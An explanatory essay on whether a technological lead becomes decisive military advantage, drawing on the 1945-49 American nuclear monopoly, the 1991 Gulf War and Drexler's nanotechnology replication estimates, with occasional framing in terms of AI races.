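# Whether a technology leader can keep a decisive lead, and how fast military advantage arises

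## The question, and the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. For the four years, one month and thirteen days between those tests, only the United States had nuclear weapons. It did not use that time to impose its terms, and it neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped the Soviet bomb programme. In 1949 American planners still thought that the Red Army could advance quickly into Western Europe, whatever damage atomic bombs did to Soviet cities.

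The American monopoly is a standard case in a wider argument about what happens when one state, company or project is first to develop a transformative technology. Some people expect the leader to extend its lead and dictate to everyone else, while others expect rivals to catch up before the lead gives it much advantage. Writers on nanotechnology debated this in the 1990s, and writers on artificial intelligence have debated it since about 2008.

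The argument is partly about whether the leader stays ahead or rivals copy, steal or reinvent the technology within months or a few years. It is also about whether a lead in the laboratory turns into weapons and plans that could settle a conflict before anyone else reacts. People often treat these as the same question, and the American monopoly shows why they shouldn't. It was long for a technological lead, but for most of it the United States had surprisingly little ability to carry out a nuclear attack.

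### Terms, and a formula for the gap

A *lead* (for the rival, a lag) is the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability and the nearest rival reaching it. The American lead in fission bombs was a little over 49 months. A *capability gap* is how much better the leader's technology is than the rival's at a given moment. *Diffusion* is the spread of a technology to others by publication, trade, imitation, theft or independent invention, and it ends leads. *Conversion* means turning a technological lead into weapons, forces and plans that change the outcome of a conflict.

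Two more terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A *decisive strategic advantage* means having enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. A *singleton* is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Someone with a decisive strategic advantage could create a singleton but might choose not to, and some people think the United States made that choice after 1945.

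The lead and the gap are linked by the pace of progress. Suppose that the leader's capability doubles every D months, so that at time t it stands at C × 2^(t/D), where C is the starting level. A rival on the same path, L months behind, stands at C × 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing the first by the second gives

gap = 2^(L/D)

The advantage a 12-month lead gives depends on how fast the technology improves. If capability doubles every 24 months, the leader's technology is 2^(12/24), or about 1.4, times as capable as its competitor's. If capability doubles every 4 months, it is 2^(12/4), or 8, times as capable. This is why people who agree about how many months separate two competitors can disagree about whether the lead matters.

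The formula assumes that both sides are on the same curve, that the doubling time is constant, and that capability can be measured on a scale where "twice as capable" is meaningful. It also doesn't show how much an eightfold gap would help on a battlefield. It fits nuclear weapons badly. The Soviet Union had no bombs before its first test, so the ratio has no finite value, but even that gap did not determine how many bombs the United States could build or where it could drop them.

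### The arsenal behind the monopoly

The American government kept the size of its stockpile secret for decades. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official count, along with the stockpile's total explosive power and the number of weapons built each year. *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, Gartner's table in a standard compilation of American historical statistics, gives higher counts for the same years.

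| Year | Bombs in stock, Department of Energy | Average yield (thousand tons of TNT) | Bombs built that year | Bombs in stock, Gartner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 20 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 20 | 7 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 20 | 4 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 25 | 43 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 25 | 123 | 235 |
| 1950 | 299 | 32 | 264 | 369 |

(The average yield is the official total megatonnage divided by the official count.)

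The two counts probably disagree less than they seem to. Merged in order from 1946, the figures run 9, 11, 13, 32, 50, 110, 170, 235, 299, 369, as one would expect if one table counted around midyear and the other at the end of December. If so, the United States had between 170 and 235 bombs when the Soviet Union tested its first. On either count, it had about thirty or fewer for more than half of the monopoly.

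American bombs barely improved between 1945 and 1949, with average yield rising by about a quarter. The stockpile's total explosive power rose about a hundredfold, doubling roughly every seven months, and nearly all of that increase came from building more bombs. So the fast-growing part of the American position was the technology already converted into weapons, and most of that growth came in the last third of the monopoly.

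The early stockpile figures, though small, overstate how many bombs were ready to use. In April 1947, when the new Atomic Energy Commission reported to President Truman, the stockpile probably held parts for seven bombs, none of them fully assembled. Norris, Cochran and Arkin, historians of the stockpile, date the start of production of the first mass-produced bomb to March 1949, five months before the Soviet test. In September 1945 the Army Air Forces had told General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that they needed at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. Groves then had fissile material for one or perhaps two. The stockpile passed the minimum of 123 in 1949, according to both counts.

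Delivering the bombs was also difficult. *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (Norris, 2013) describes the first carrier as a B-29 with a single bomb aboard. This propeller-driven bomber from the Second World War was already ageing as jet interceptors came into service, and it needed special modification for atomic work. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) puts the wartime cost of refitting the aircraft and training their crews at $76 million. The B-29 could not strike the Soviet interior from American soil, so planners needed either airfields in places such as Britain, Okinawa and Karachi or refuelling in flight. The first tanker aircraft arrived only in late 1948.

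### What the planners thought the bombs would do

Pincher, an outline war plan of 1946, called for an atomic air offensive against Soviet war industry but had no detailed list of targets. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Early War Plans*, the planners did not have enough intelligence on the Soviet Union to get beyond generalities. Its successor, the 1947 plan Broiler, called for bombers to attack twenty large urban areas. Broiler's planners estimated that the Soviet Union could mobilise 245 divisions and overrun most of Europe in 45 days. Demobilisation had meanwhile shrunk the American army from 8.3 million during the war to 990,000 by the middle of 1947, with one division left in Europe.

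By 1948 the plan, now called Trojan, assigned atomic bombs to 70 target areas, which the Strategic Air Command expected to hit in about 30 days. That October the Secretary of Defense asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what such an offensive would accomplish. They gave the problem to a committee under an Air Force general, Hubert Harmon, which reported on 12 May 1949. The report was, according to its archival entry, the first systematic attempt to estimate both the destruction and how far that destruction would decide a war.

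Harmon, Rice and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, expected that even a completely successful atomic offensive would not make the Soviet government capitulate or critically weaken its hold over the population. They expected the offensive to cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but the loss would not be permanent unless further attacks followed. As many as 2.7 million people would die, another 4 million would be casualties, and life would become vastly harder for the rest of the 28 million inhabitants of the target cities. The committee thought most Soviet citizens would conclude that their government's propaganda had been right, and would fight harder.

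The Red Army's capacity to advance rapidly into selected parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East also "would not be seriously impaired" by the bombs, though the army would weaken later as petroleum ran short. The allies that the United States most wanted to protect would therefore have been the first to suffer from an American attack.

These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target. The committee had instructions to leave out the chances of delivery, which the Joint Chiefs were having examined separately. The numbers are in that sense a best case. They are also informed guesses, especially about morale, as the Chiefs noted when they forwarded the conclusions in July 1949. The Chiefs were somewhat more hopeful than the committee about what the bombing would do to industry. They pointed out that petroleum would suffer much more than industry on average, and that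 so much destruction in so short a time ought to slow recovery.

The same report strongly endorses the bomb. Harmon and colleagues called it the only means of rapidly doing serious damage to the Soviet capacity for war, judged the advantages of early use "transcending", and urged every reasonable effort to deliver as many bombs as possible. They thought the bomb would help greatly to win a long war but would not remove the need for armies, conventional bombing and psychological warfare.

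Secrecy made all this harder to plan. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) describes a 1949 speech in which Senator Brien McMahon, the principal author of the law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, asked whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred. Only the atomic energy commissioners, senior officers and a few others knew. The joint intelligence committee that estimated what Soviet armies could do in a war had no information on the timing or scale of American atomic attacks, so it left their effect out.

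### What espionage saved the Soviet programme

The monopoly ended in 1949 partly because of Soviet spying. Ord reports that spying is often estimated to have brought the Soviet bomb forward by one to two years, though he grants that nobody can know for sure. If the estimate is right, the monopoly would have lasted five or six years without the spies.

Most of the time saved came from avoiding wrong turns. Soviet physicists had considered only reactors in which uranium and the moderator (the material that slows neutrons down) form a uniform mixture. They calculated correctly that such a reactor needs enriched uranium, which they could not make. In March 1943 they learned from stolen documents that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. They reconsidered the problem and almost at once found the solution, which was to arrange lumps of uranium in a lattice. That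 month they also learned that a reactor produces plutonium and that plutonium could be used in a bomb. They might otherwise have learned this in August 1945, and the historian Richard Rhodes bases his two-year estimate mainly on that difference. Later the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, supplied a very detailed account of the implosion design.

Ord estimates that knowledge of a breakthrough in the British or American programme usually reached Moscow after roughly two months to two years. Some of what the Soviet programme needed was public. Hiroshima proved that a bomb was possible, which removed the greatest risk in funding one. Three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account of isotope separation, reactors and plutonium production. Soviet readers compared its first and second releases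 sentence by sentence, noticed a missing line, and learned from it of a reactor problem that the Americans had meant to keep secret.

Although the ideas spread quickly, the Soviet Union did not have a bomb until 1949. American spending suggests that the delay came from the industrial work required. About two thirds of the $1.8 billion that the American programme spent up to August 1945 went on building plants, and the project employed some 125,000 people at its peak. Engineers could learn what to build from stolen papers, but they still needed uranium and factories, and the Soviet Union was short of both. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, estimated that the uranium Soviet forces found in defeated Germany brought the first Soviet plutonium reactor forward by about a year. The spies are usually credited with saving a similar amount of time.

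Later American leads over the Soviet Union were shorter. The United States tested a fusion bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion in 1953 and a true fusion bomb in 1955, according to Ord, who adapts his dates from a table of technology races by Bostrom. Other states took longer to build a fission bomb. Britain had one in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Norris concludes that over the whole Cold War the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance, and that the United States could never sustain its superiority or take advantage of it.

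### A decisive advantage left unused?

Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The best known is the mathematician John von Neumann, who had worked on the bomb and in 1948 became a consultant to RAND, a research organisation set up to advise the Air Force. He was confident that Soviet spies already had much of the design, so he reasoned that the Soviets would eventually build an arsenal and that war would follow once they had. He thought a war fought early, against an enemy without nuclear weapons, would be far less destructive than one fought later, and he therefore recommended a first strike. He is often quoted as saying that if you propose bombing the Soviets at five o'clock today, he will ask why not at one.

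Von Neumann's argument is valid in form, but it depends on the premise that war was inevitable. The two powers never fought that war. This does not quite refute him, because they may have avoided it by luck, and the outcome alone can't show whether they did. But anyone who proposes killing millions of people to prevent a worse war needs to be very sure that the worse war is coming, and von Neumann had no way to be that sure.

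The AI researcher Paul Christiano reopened the question in 2018 to explore how abruptly a technology can change the balance of power. He thought nuclear weapons were the clearest case on record. He argued that physics offers only a few kinds of stored energy, with a huge jump in density from chemical to nuclear, and that war is quite sensitive to energy density. A chain reaction also cannot start out weak and improve year by year. By his rough figures, the weapons took about four years to make and about four more to become substantially more cost-effective than conventional explosives, while the wider economy took about twenty years to double. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons was a decisive strategic advantage, but that a two-year lead would not have been. He thought the United States probably had this advantage and could, for instance, have kept the Soviet Union from getting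 the bomb, but did not press it. He offered this as a sketch and asked people who knew the history to correct it.

Several replies argued, consistent with the stockpile figures, that the United States had few bombs, poor aircraft to carry them, and no prospect of crippling an industrial economy with what was ready in 1948. One added that the Soviet nuclear programme was spread over secret sites, which the bombers of the time could neither find nor destroy. Another argued that a four-year lead in fighters, tanks or codebreaking would also have reversed the outcome of the Second World War, so the advantage came from the length of the lead rather than from anything special about fission.

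The best defence of Christiano's view starts from the fact that the United States had decided not to use its arsenal. Had it meant to coerce the Soviet Union in 1945, it would have kept its factories on a war footing, maintained its bombs and fought for control of the air before using them. It would only have needed to make the Soviet Union surrender, not destroy it, and one commenter thought that a dozen working bombs might have been enough. The production record gives this defence some support. The United States built 4 bombs in 1947 and 123 in 1949, which suggests that the early numbers were low partly because of its priorities. But there were also physical limits on production. By the figures that Ord uses, the uranium plants were producing enough material for one bomb every two months at the end of the war. The plutonium route produced more, but the plants available in September 1945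 could not have met the Air Forces' request for 123 bombs soon. The Harmon committee's findings also contradict the claim about a dozen bombs, since the committee did not expect surrender after attacks on 70 target areas.

The American government was also unwilling to use its monopoly to threaten Moscow. A government ready to do so is unlikely to have cut its army by seven million men in two years. Late in 1949 the Joint Chiefs drafted planning guidance for the new NATO alliance that assumed atomic weapons "will be used". Kenneth Condit's official history, *JCS and National Policy*, records that they changed the words to "may be used" after a general on the Defense Secretary's staff objected that the President had made no such decision. In September 1950, after the monopoly had ended, the Air Force removed Major General Orvil Anderson from command of its war college for talking publicly about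 preventive war.

The argument is hard to settle because capacity and willingness affected each other. A government that does not intend to use a weapon builds few of them, and then has few to use if it changes its mind. Willingness also depends on how long the leader expects its lead to last. The Broiler war plan predicted a Soviet bomb by 1952, and some Americans expected to have ten or twenty years. People who think they have that long see little reason to act at once, and those who believed von Neumann's shorter estimate could not prove it.

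On the available evidence, the United States did not have a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense. Until 1948 it had too few bombs, and in 1949 its own experts expected that even if every bomb reached its target, the Soviet Union would suffer terrible damage but not surrender. It is harder to dismiss the narrower claim that a determined American government could have frightened the Soviet Union into giving up its bomb programme, since nobody tried. Such a policy would have needed inspectors who could find hidden plants, and American intelligence was not good at that. One of Christiano's commenters pointed out that in 1968 the CIA was still writing that Israel might start a weapons programme, about two years after Israel had built a bomb.

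Participants in the same exchange disagreed about how much of this applies to AI. Producing a useful number of physical weapons takes a long time after the first one works, and the American lead ran out during that time. One commenter thought the nuclear case was a poor guide because software can be copied as soon as it is written. But a program still has to act through machines, networks or people to win a war, and a state leading in AI today, unlike the United States in 1948, would face rivals who can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

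## The 1991 Gulf War and what a generation of technology was worth

In 1948 only the United States had atomic bombs, but it had just a few dozen and a poor way of delivering them. In the 1991 Gulf War it fought with weapons it had already built in large numbers and crews that had trained on them for years. The war therefore gives some idea of what a technological lead is worth once a country has built the weapons and trained people to use them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, later used the war to argue that a lead of months in AI could be decisive.

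Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. A coalition led by the United States bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks, began its ground attack on 24 February 1991, and won 100 hours later. In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the defence analyst Stephen Biddle puts the coalition at 795,000 troops and its dead at 240, or fewer than one in 3,000. Israel's loss rate was more than ten times as high in the Six-Day War of 1967, and Germany's was more than twenty times as high in Poland in 1939 and France in 1940. Every published forecast of coalition casualties was too high, the best by a factor of three and most by a factor of more than ten.

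The Iraqi figures are much less certain. During the war the American command thought it faced 547,000 soldiers. In *The Wages of War*, Conetta (2003) puts the number who actually deployed at 360,000, of whom some 150,000 deserted under the bombing. That would have left about 200,000 when the ground attack began, and the Air Force's official survey arrived at a similar number. Soon after the war, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told reporters that nobody was ever likely to know how many Iraqis had died (Los Angeles Times, *Number of Iraqis Killed in War May Never Be Known*, 1991). Conetta estimates that 20,000 to 26,000 soldiers and about 3,500 civilians were killed. If he is right, roughly 80 to 110 Iraqi soldiers died for each coalition soldier.

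Equipment losses were even more lopsided. The Department of Defense's *Conduct of the Persian Gulf War* (1992) estimates that Iraq lost 3,800 tanks to air and ground attack, compared with 15 American tanks lost. Coalition pilots flew more than 100,000 sorties and lost 38 fixed-wing aircraft, or one for every 2,600 sorties.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

The best-documented ground battle of the war took place on 26 February near the 73 Easting, a grid line on the military map. The American 2nd Armored Cavalry Regiment was driving east through a sandstorm to find the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. One of its units, Eagle Troop, had about 140 soldiers, nine M1A1 tanks and twelve Bradleys, which are lighter armoured vehicles with a small cannon and anti-tank missiles.

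Eagle Troop's captain, H.R. McMaster, recalls in *Battle of 73 Easting* that his tank came over a slight rise at 4:18 p.m. and he counted eight Iraqi tanks in prepared positions. The laser rangefinder showed 1,420 metres. His gunner destroyed one tank, then another about three seconds later. Two Iraqi T-72 tanks fired back, but their shells fell short. When the other eight American tanks crossed the rise, they destroyed eight more T-72s with their first shots. Two kilometres further on, seventeen Iraqi tanks were parked in reserve, and Eagle Troop reached them before they could deploy. After 23 minutes, the troop had driven through four kilometres of defences without a casualty.

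Two neighbouring troops fought similar actions. Together the three troops had 68 armoured vehicles, and they attacked a whole brigade. They lost one Bradley and one soldier to Iraqi fire. Counts of wrecked Iraqi armoured vehicles differ. A team that surveyed the battlefield for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, listed 56 in the parts it covered. Biddle's total is 113, which includes vehicles lost in Iraqi counterattacks later that evening.

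Several pieces of equipment helped the Americans. The M1A1 had a thermal sight, which forms an image from heat and so works in darkness and through a good deal of dust. An after-action report in GulfLINK (1998), a Pentagon archive of documents on the war, says that soldiers in another cavalry unit that same afternoon could see less than 300 metres with the naked eye and just under 1,000 metres with thermal sights. The tank's 120-millimetre gun also outranged anything the Iraqis had. Biddle credits it with first-shot kills at 3,000 metres. A participant's account, The National Interest's *How the Battle of 73 Easting Was Won*, claims more than three miles in open desert and says few Iraqi tanks could shoot accurately at half that distance.

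The desert had few landmarks, so navigation also mattered. According to Defense Media Network, commanders advanced uncertainly, using thermal sights and a handful of commercial GPS receivers. McMaster used a GPS receiver to steer towards the Iraqi reserve, although his troop's navigation devices had failed for a while that morning. The coalition had controlled the sky since almost the first day of the war, weeks earlier, because of its stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect on radar, and its attacks on Iraqi radars and missiles.

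### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of combat that shows why a side doesn't need to be a hundred times better to win by a hundred to one.

Suppose that Blue has B units still fighting and Red has R. Each Blue unit destroys b Red units per minute, and each Red unit destroys r Blue units per minute. Red then loses bB units per minute and Blue loses rR:

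dR/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −rR

Dividing the second equation by the first removes time and leaves dB/dR = rR/(bB), or bB dB = rR dR. Adding this up from the start of the battle, when the numbers were B₀ and R₀, gives

b(B₀² − B²) = r(R₀² − R²)

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness per unit times the square of its numbers, so an army outnumbered two to one needs units four times as effective to match its enemy.

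If the sides start equal in number and fight until Red has nothing left, the share of Blue that survives is √(1 − 1/k), where k = b/r and a Blue unit is k times as effective as a Red one.

| Blue's advantage per unit (k) | Share of Blue lost | Red units lost for each Blue unit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29% | 3.4 |
| 4 | 13% | 7.5 |
| 10 | 5% | 19.5 |

The exchange ratio is close to twice the quality ratio because advantages compound. A Red unit that Blue destroys early can't shoot for the rest of the battle.

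The derivation needs strong assumptions. Every unit can see and fire at every enemy unit, and shifts at once to a new target when the old one is destroyed. There is no cover, the rates of destruction never change, and nobody retreats, surrenders or brings up reinforcements. If soldiers fire blindly into an area, or fight one against one in a narrow pass, a linear law replaces the square law, and a side twice as good loses half its force rather than 29 per cent.

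Tests against real battles have given the square law limited support. In the 1950s J. H. Engel fitted the equations to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945 and closely matched the daily American strength. But nobody had recorded daily Japanese losses, so he had to take them from the model. For the German offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944, analysts had daily figures for both sides. In the 1990s Jerome Bracken found that something like the linear law fitted those figures best, but Ronald Fricker reworked them and found that neither the linear law nor the square law fitted best. The square law helps show how an advantage can build on itself, but it forecasts casualties poorly.

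It also leaves most of 73 Easting unexplained. If 68 American vehicles fought 113 Iraqi ones and lost one, the formula gives k = 113² / (68² − 67²), or about 95. No comparison of guns, sights and armour comes near that. Some of the excess may come from the Iraqis entering the battle piecemeal. If the Americans met them in five equal groups, one after another, the required advantage falls to about 19, which is still very large. The simplest explanation is that r was close to zero, meaning that most Iraqi vehicles were hardly hitting anything or weren't shooting at all. The debate about the Gulf War is largely about why Iraqi fire was so ineffective.

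### The case for a revolution in military affairs

One answer is that new technology had changed the nature of war. Soviet officers had worried in the 1980s that American sensors, computers and guided weapons, linked together, would let NATO find and destroy armoured forces far behind the front. They called this a "military-technical revolution". Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, had been interested in the idea since before the Gulf War. His small staff, which compared American forces with those of rivals, took it up, and it became known in America as the "revolution in military affairs".

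Andrew Krepinevich, who had worked for Marshall, set out the theory of military revolutions in *Cavalry to Computer* (1994). He listed about ten since the fourteenth century and argued that new technology is never enough to make one. An army must also build the technology into whole systems, find new ways of fighting with them and reorganise itself around them. An army that does all this can become ten or more times as effective. The usual example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. France had many good tanks, but Germany had worked out how to use its own more effectively. Eliot Cohen, who directed the Air Force's survey of the Gulf War, expected information technology to make the quality of forces matter more than their size.

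The Gulf War looked like strong evidence for this. Precise bombing crippled Iraqi command posts and air defences in days, and the coalition's army then defeated the remaining forces. The Department of Defense wrote of a "military-technological revolution" and compared it to the arrival of tanks, aircraft and carriers. It concluded that the United States had to preserve the advantages of being a generation ahead, partly by restricting the spread of advanced weapons. American generals promoted the war as a preview of future wars, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *A Less than Splendid Little War*. Malkasian's *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* recounts how the bombing that made Serbia give way over Kosovo in 1999 strengthened the belief that air power could do most of the fighting, even though Kosovar forces had also fought on the ground.

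Marshall was more cautious than many of his followers. He compared the early 1990s to the early 1920s, when the tank and the aircraft existed but no army had worked out how to use them. He thought the Gulf War was only a first glimpse, and that the larger advantage would go to whoever reorganised first. His theory is therefore hard to test against 1991 alone.

The Department of Defense was cautious too, pointing out that the coalition had had months to deploy, excellent bases in Saudi Arabia, and an open desert that gave vehicles no cover. It also judged that Iraq was even further behind in training its soldiers than in equipping them.

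### Biddle's reply: technology punished mistakes

Biddle based his argument on that gap in training. He first tested the usual explanations one at a time against what had happened on the ground.

Much of the Iraqi army survived the bombing that preceded the ground war. The bombing knocked out about 48 per cent of Iraqi tanks, but less than 24 per cent of the Republican Guard's. About 2,000 tanks survived, at least 600 of them in units that fought back. By comparison, the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944, and that month a German force with 230 tanks destroyed 500 British and Canadian tanks in a single operation.

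Superior American tanks don't explain the result either. The Marines attacked mostly in M60A1 tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights or modern armour, and lost fewer tanks than the Army did. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units in M1A1s fought hundreds of mock battles and nearly always lost to a resident American force that played the enemy with simulated T-72s.

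Numbers don't explain the result any better. At Medina Ridge, an American brigade attacked a Republican Guard brigade of about its own size head-on and destroyed it without losing a soldier. The Iraqis fought badly, but so had many earlier armies, and none of their opponents had suffered such light losses.

Biddle's own explanation is that the coalition's skill and technology interacted with the Iraqis' mistakes. The Republican Guard had piled loose sand in front of its tanks instead of digging them into the earth. The sand stopped no shells and made each tank's position visible for thousands of metres across the flat desert. McMaster also remembered that the mounds were easy to see with the naked eye. Iraqi observation posts gave no warning of the American approach, although a single word by radio would have been enough.

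Weeks of bombing had also taught Iraqi crews that vehicles were targets and that an explosion meant an air raid. So when the American tanks opened fire, many of the crews were in shelters or ran to them. In one troop's sector, 18 minutes passed before anyone saw the Iraqis shoot back. The crews' absence from their vehicles explains much of the missing Iraqi fire. Control of the air therefore reduced that fire even where it hadn't destroyed the tanks, but only because nobody had warned the crews of the ground attack.

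To test the idea, Biddle used a computer model called Janus, in which analysts at the Institute for Defense Analyses refought 73 Easting vehicle by vehicle. They changed the equipment and the errors and kept the rest of the battle the same. He reports these average American losses:

| Thermal sights | Control of the air | Iraqi errors | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Bad positions and no warning (as in the battle) | 2 |
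| Yes | Yes | Bad positions only | about 2 |
| Yes | Yes | No warning only | 5 |
| Yes | Yes | None | almost 50 |
| No | Yes | Bad positions and no warning | 16 |
| No | Yes | Bad positions only | 39 |
| No | No | Bad positions and no warning | 40 |

In the run with full American technology and no Iraqi errors, the Americans lost more than 70 per cent of their force and destroyed only about 30 Iraqi vehicles, compared with 86 in the run that copied the real battle. The thermal sights lost their value because a properly dug-in tank stays below ground until its commander sees a target. The Americans found no targets at long range, so the fight took place at short range, where both sides could see each other.

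The value of American equipment depended on how well both sides fought. Thermal sights saved 14 American vehicles when the Iraqis made both mistakes, and 37 when they had warning but bad positions. In another run with full technology and both Iraqi mistakes, the analysts spread the American vehicles out in a straggling column, as a poorly trained unit might arrive, and American losses rose from 2 to more than 25.

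Biddle concluded that technology was widening the gap between skilled and unskilled armies. It let skilled armies beat careless enemies with far fewer losses, but did little to change wars between equally skilled armies. He therefore warned the Pentagon against cutting training to buy new weapons sooner.

The simulations use one model and cover one battle. In the "no errors" run, the Iraqis fight to American standards of gunnery, maintenance and coordination, because Janus applies those standards to every soldier by default. The almost 50 losses are therefore what the Americans might have suffered against an equally skilled enemy with worse equipment. The result also depends on how the Iraqi tanks were dug in. When the Army ran its own version, in which the tanks' hulls were protected but their turrets were always exposed, American losses stayed low.

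The table can also support the case for decisive leads. A single uncorrected mistake was enough to get the Iraqi brigade destroyed while its opponent lost five vehicles or fewer. If an army has to do nearly everything right to survive against better technology, most armies will not survive. Biddle accepts part of this. He thought the United States could win again with very low losses against any opponent as unskilled as Iraq, even in other terrain, but doubted that such opponents were common enough to make 1991 the pattern for future wars.

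### His critics

The political scientist John Mueller argued in *The Perfect Enemy* that the Iraqi army was much smaller than people had thought and barely fought. The physicist Mark Gubrud later made a related objection in the debate about nanotechnology, that Iraq was no peer of the United States. Mueller's description fits the conscripts on the border, who surrendered in large numbers, but not the Republican Guard at 73 Easting, which kept firing as American tanks passed within a few hundred metres and counterattacked after dark.

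Other critics accepted that some Iraqis fought but disagreed about why their resistance achieved so little. In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) presents and answers their views. Thomas Keaney gave most of the credit to air power, while Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts gave it to situation awareness, the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was.

Daryl Press argued that either the coalition's skill or its technology alone would have been enough. For skill he cited Burqan, where lightly equipped Marines repelled an Iraqi counterattack without loss. Biddle replied that fighting Iraqis on the move, as the Marines did there, is far easier than attacking a prepared position. For technology Press cited Wadi al Batin, where Iraqi tanks fired from very close range and, he said, could not penetrate the M1's armour. Biddle replied that at least 76 T-72s had scored only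 four to eleven hits there, against fully exposed targets. The few shells that struck the American tanks from the side or rear went through, and the Iraqis destroyed four M1s.

Biddle makes the stronger case on his own question, why the coalition's losses were so low. Press asked a looser question, why the victory was so one-sided, which may be more useful for judging whether a lead is decisive. Biddle says that the coalition's victory surprised nobody. With ten times as many dead, about 2,400, the coalition would have lost soldiers at roughly the rate Israel did in 1967, and Israel won that war in six days. A more skilled Iraqi army could have inflicted much heavier losses, and the prospect of those losses might have changed whether the coalition chose to fight, but it is less clear that Iraqi skill would have changed who won.

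### Iraq in 2003 and Ukraine since 2022

The United States invaded Iraq again in March 2003, with a smaller force and better precision weapons than in 1991, against an army that sanctions and defeat had weakened further. Baghdad fell in three weeks. Conetta counts about 201 coalition dead up to 1 May. Between 11,000 and 15,000 Iraqis, including civilians, probably died in the same weeks. Both schools could cite this result as support, since the Americans had better technology and the Iraqis had not become more skilled.

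In 1991 the coalition freed Kuwait and left Saddam Hussein in power. In 2003 a second US-led coalition removed him, and the United States governed Iraq for a time. An insurgency then killed far more American soldiers than the invasion had, mostly with roadside bombs, rifles and other cheap weapons. The lead in technology was decisive against the Iraqi army and government, but much less useful for controlling the population afterwards.

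When Russia attacked Ukraine in February 2022, it had many more modern aircraft, missiles and armoured vehicles than Ukraine. Its columns drove towards Kyiv along a few roads, strung out and with little support from infantry or artillery, and within six weeks they had withdrawn from the region. They resembled the straggling American column in Biddle's simulation, although the Russians also faced a much more determined defender than the Iraqis had been. In the summer of 2023 Ukraine attacked with German Leopard tanks and American Bradleys, which were generally better than the vehicles facing them. The Russians had spent months laying minefields and digging trenches, and the Ukrainians gained only a few miles.

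Neither case is a clean test of what a generation's lead can do. Ukraine had few Western tanks and no control of the air, while Western weapons and intelligence partly offset Russia's early advantage. Precision weapons had also spread widely since 1991, so both armies could hit what they could see. But the war in Ukraine does show how quickly a capable enemy can counter a new weapon. Russian jamming sharply reduced the accuracy of some American GPS-guided shells within months of their arrival. The Department of Defense noted that nobody interfered with American satellite systems in 1991. The ground war that year also ended in 100 hours, which gave Iraq no time to adapt.

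## Nanotechnology arms race arguments, 1986 to 1999

Weapons have usually taken years to produce in quantity after their invention. That delay lasted for most of the American nuclear monopoly. In the 1980s and 1990s, a few writers considered whether nanotechnology might shorten this stage to days. If they were right, a state only slightly ahead in research could build an overwhelming force before its rivals had time to respond.

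### The assembler

The idea comes from the engineer K. Eric Drexler. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler (1986) pointed out that ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in huge numbers at once, by cutting, melting or etching. Even the transistors of the time each held trillions of atoms. He proposed a programmable machine much smaller than a bacterium, called an *assembler*. Its arm would pick up reactive molecules and bond them to chosen spots on a workpiece, a few atoms at a time. He thought assemblers could build almost anything that the laws of nature allow, including more assemblers.

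Drexler's main evidence was that living cells already contain machines of this kind. A ribosome makes a protein by joining amino acids in the order specified by a strand of RNA. He expected engineers to learn to design their own proteins, use them to build simple molecular machines, and then use those machines to build tougher ones from materials such as diamond. In 1986 he thought this would take ten to fifty years.

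The ribosome proves that a molecular machine can follow a program. It is weaker evidence that such a machine could build almost anything, because ribosomes make only proteins.

### Why copying seemed to remove the delay

Drexler estimated that a self-copying machine, with its arms, instruction tape and a simple computer, would contain fewer than 150 million atoms. To be safe, he assumed a billion. If the machine placed a million atoms per second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes.

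Each copy of the machine can make copies too, so the total doubles every 1,000 seconds and passes 68 billion after 36 doublings, or ten hours. Drexler calculated that the machines would weigh a ton in less than a day and outweigh the Earth in less than two, if they didn't run out of chemicals long before that.

The same machines could also make other things. A ton of them, reprogrammed, could build a ton of weapons about as quickly as it could copy itself. If a stock of machines doubles every T, it grows from a mass m to a mass M in

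time = T × log₂(M/m)

Growing from one kilogram to a million tonnes takes about 30 doublings. The table shows how long that takes at different copying speeds. It also shows the numerical advantage of a 30-day lead, calculated from the earlier formula for the capability gap with the copying time as the doubling time.

| Time to make one copy | From 1 kg to a million tonnes | Advantage from a 30-day lead |
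|---|---|---|
| 1,000 seconds | 8 hours | limited only by materials and energy |
| 1 day | 30 days | about a billion to one |
| 1 month | 2.5 years | 2 to 1 |
| 1 year | 30 years | 1.06 to 1 |

By comparison, the total explosive power of the early American nuclear stockpile doubled about every seven months.

The need for raw materials, power and cooling soon limits growth at these rates. Drexler calculated that a flat sheet of assemblers would take more than a year to build a slab one metre thick, and that a sheet fast enough to do it in a day might overheat. He proposed making small parts in many places at once and having larger machines join them.

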